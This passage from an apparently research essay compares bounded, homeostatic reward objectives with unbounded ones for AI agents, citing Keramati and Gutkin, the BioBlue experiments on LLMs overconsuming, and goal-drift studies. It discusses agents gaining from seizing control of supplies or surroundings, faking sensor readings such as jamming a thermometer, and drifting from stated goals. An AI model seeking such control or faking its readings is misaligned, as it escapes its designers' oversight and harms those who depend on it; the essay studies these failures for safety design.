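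Adding up rewards in a fixed ratio has no such effect. If food and water each earned one point per unit, an agent could collect only food and score as well as one that balanced the two. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals' needs compete, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses neural networks and the same kind of homeostatic reward to model feeding over long periods.

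This is a good argument against gluttony, but it can strengthen the motive for general control. If one depot supplies ten needs and its closure would drop all ten levels to 0, the first round of securing it is worth about 129 instead of 41. If the designer adds up the squared distances, it is worth 409. Control over the depot, like money or political influence, serves every need at once, so acquiring it requires no trade-off between needs.

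An agent's needs compete for its time. An animal that spends all day guarding its food goes thirsty, which probably explains much of the moderation people see in nature. Software that can run many copies of itself doesn't face this trade-off. An AI's restraint would have to come from a need that taking over would itself violate, such as the boiler regulator's preference that operators can reach the controls.

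### When the set-point or the reading is wrong

Boundedness helps most when the designer has made a moderate mistake. If a patient needs a level of 8 and the designer chooses a set-point of 10, a feeding robot overshoots by 2 units and stops. A robot that maximised the level would keep going. The benefit disappears if the set-point is out of reach. A robot with a set-point of 50 for a quantity that can't exceed 20 never stops trying to increase it.

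The agent can also misjudge what it is getting. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals judge food and water by taste and smell, before digestion has had any effect. In an experiment they simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but never learned to peck one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The second key would have met the need for water without the taste. Saccharin does the opposite, because it tastes as if it contains calories but has none.

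An artificial agent scored on its readings can gain by faking them, like the greenhouse controller that jams its thermometer. A set-point may make this easier, since the agent has to fake only one number.

Keramati and Gutkin also model overeating, by giving very tasty food a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. They show that when the drive is the squared distance from the set-point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set-point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. With a set-point of 10 and meals of size 3, a bonus of 6 makes the agent behave as though its set-point were 11, and a bonus of 30 makes it behave as though its set-point were 15. A designer who adds a reward for being helpful, or for finishing tasks, to an otherwise bounded objective may shift the target in the same way without noticing, because the set-point in the code doesn't change.

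### Specified as bounded, learned as unbounded

Even a correct set-point determines only the agent's rewards during training, and the agent may learn something different from them. Suppose a learner trains where food is scarce, so that its level h never exceeds 7 before a meal, and each meal raises it by 3. Every meal then gives a reward of at least 9. If the learner ignores its own level, it will conclude that eating is always rewarded. If it takes the level into account, it can work out that the reward for a meal is 51 − 6h, and correctly predict that eating stops being rewarded above 8.5, a level it has never reached before a meal. The training rewards are the same in both cases, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal which rule the agent had learned.

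Language models can be used to test a related gap, between a stated objective and the behaviour that follows. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, each run for ten trials of 100 steps. The model was given the current numbers as text, replied with how much to consume or harvest, and was then shown its rewards. In the homeostasis tasks, random fluctuations also moved the levels, and deviations within a small range around the target, called a dead band, carried no penalty.

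| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Keep one level near its target | Mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Often drove one far above its target, or neglected one |
| Harvest two resources with diminishing returns | Often put everything into one |
| Harvest a renewable resource | GPT-4o mini harvested too little and fell into repetitive cycles; Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much |

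In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began consuming a resource it already had too much of. By the end, that resource's level was more than 220 units above its target. In another trial, the model increased its consumption by about five units at a time until it consumed 325 units in a single step. By then the level was almost 11,000 units above its target.

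Failures in the diminishing-returns task were less obvious. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku initially divided its ten units per step between two resources, but from the eleventh step it harvested only one of them, and it ended with 1,076 units of that resource and 154 of the other. If the value of each resource were the logarithm of its total, one more unit of the neglected resource would then have been worth about seven times as much as one more unit of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved results but did not prevent such failures.

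Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and published the logs separately, so the examples show that runaway behaviour happens, but not how often. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some trials succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they started to fail.

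The set-up may have encouraged excess, because the prompt told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" and consumption itself earned some reward alongside the penalty for missing the target. But the models coped with the single-level task, which had nearly identical instructions, even when they had to wait for a high level to come down. Something about handling two objectives seems to contribute to the excess. A later version of *BioBlue* suggests that models increasingly copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions, but it does not explain why this happens only with several objectives.

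The current numbers were enough to choose a good action at every step, so a designer could remove the history that the models may have been copying. That wouldn't work for tasks where the agent has to remember what happened. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that training which adds rewards linearly favours extremes, and they propose, but haven't tested, training with rewards that level off.

Both models are now old. A February 2026 revision of the paper still used them, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a simulated stock-trading job. Newer models stuck to an assigned goal better under pressure, but many were still prone to drift when their history contained an agent that had already drifted. In a test where the history showed the same agent pursuing the opposite goal, results varied widely between model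 families, and a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to its new goal well. This fits the copying explanation, but the test had no set-points, so it can't show whether newer models would keep two levels in balance.

In earlier work, Pihlakas and colleagues describe eight gridworld environments on the same themes, covering homeostasis, diminishing returns, sustainability and sharing resources with other agents. Resource sharing is closest to the problem of supply, because an agent can satisfy its own needs and still leave too little for others. According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose, comparisons in an extended version suggest that language models and standard reinforcement learners may share some weaknesses.

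These results undermine the assumption that describing a bounded goal is enough to produce a bounded agent. They don't refute the case for bounded rewards, since nobody trained the models on the set-points they were supposed to keep to. An active inference planner that computes its scores from a stored preference distribution wouldn't lose track of its target after 40 steps, but Wen's design might, because it relies on a language model to reason about the preferences in words.

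### Holding a level steady and leaving it alone

A designer can get a finite appetite, caution around a safe state and limited damage from a slightly wrong target in either framework, because all three come from the shape of the objective. Neither framework makes the agent leave supplies, sensors or people alone unless its objective covers them. The frameworks do differ in how they treat ordinary variation around the target.

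Suppose a level averages 10 and normally varies with a standard deviation of 1. The agent could reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 by seizing control of its surroundings. The table compares three objectives, in nats per step, where lower is better. The first is a squared-distance penalty. The second has a dead band of 3 units on either side of the target and penalises only the excess. The third is the risk for an active inference agent that sees the level directly and whose preferences have the same spread as the normal variation.

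| Objective | Normal variation | Tight control |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.5000 | 0.0050 |
| Squared distance beyond a dead band | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Matching a bell-shaped preference | 0.0000 | 1.8076 |

The plain set-point agent gains about half a nat per step from tight control, so its finite target doesn't remove its incentive to seek more control. The dead band removes nearly all of that gain, and even a tiny penalty for taking control would outweigh the rest. Only the active inference agent does worse under tight control, as the boiler regulator did with its 99% target.

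The same preference gives the active inference agent a reason to add variation when the surroundings are calm. If the level naturally varied by only 0.1, the agent would gain 1.8 nats per step by making it vary by 1. A medical robot with these preferences would have a reason to disturb a patient's blood sugar if it was unusually stable. The reward maximiser with a dead band would have no reason to intervene.
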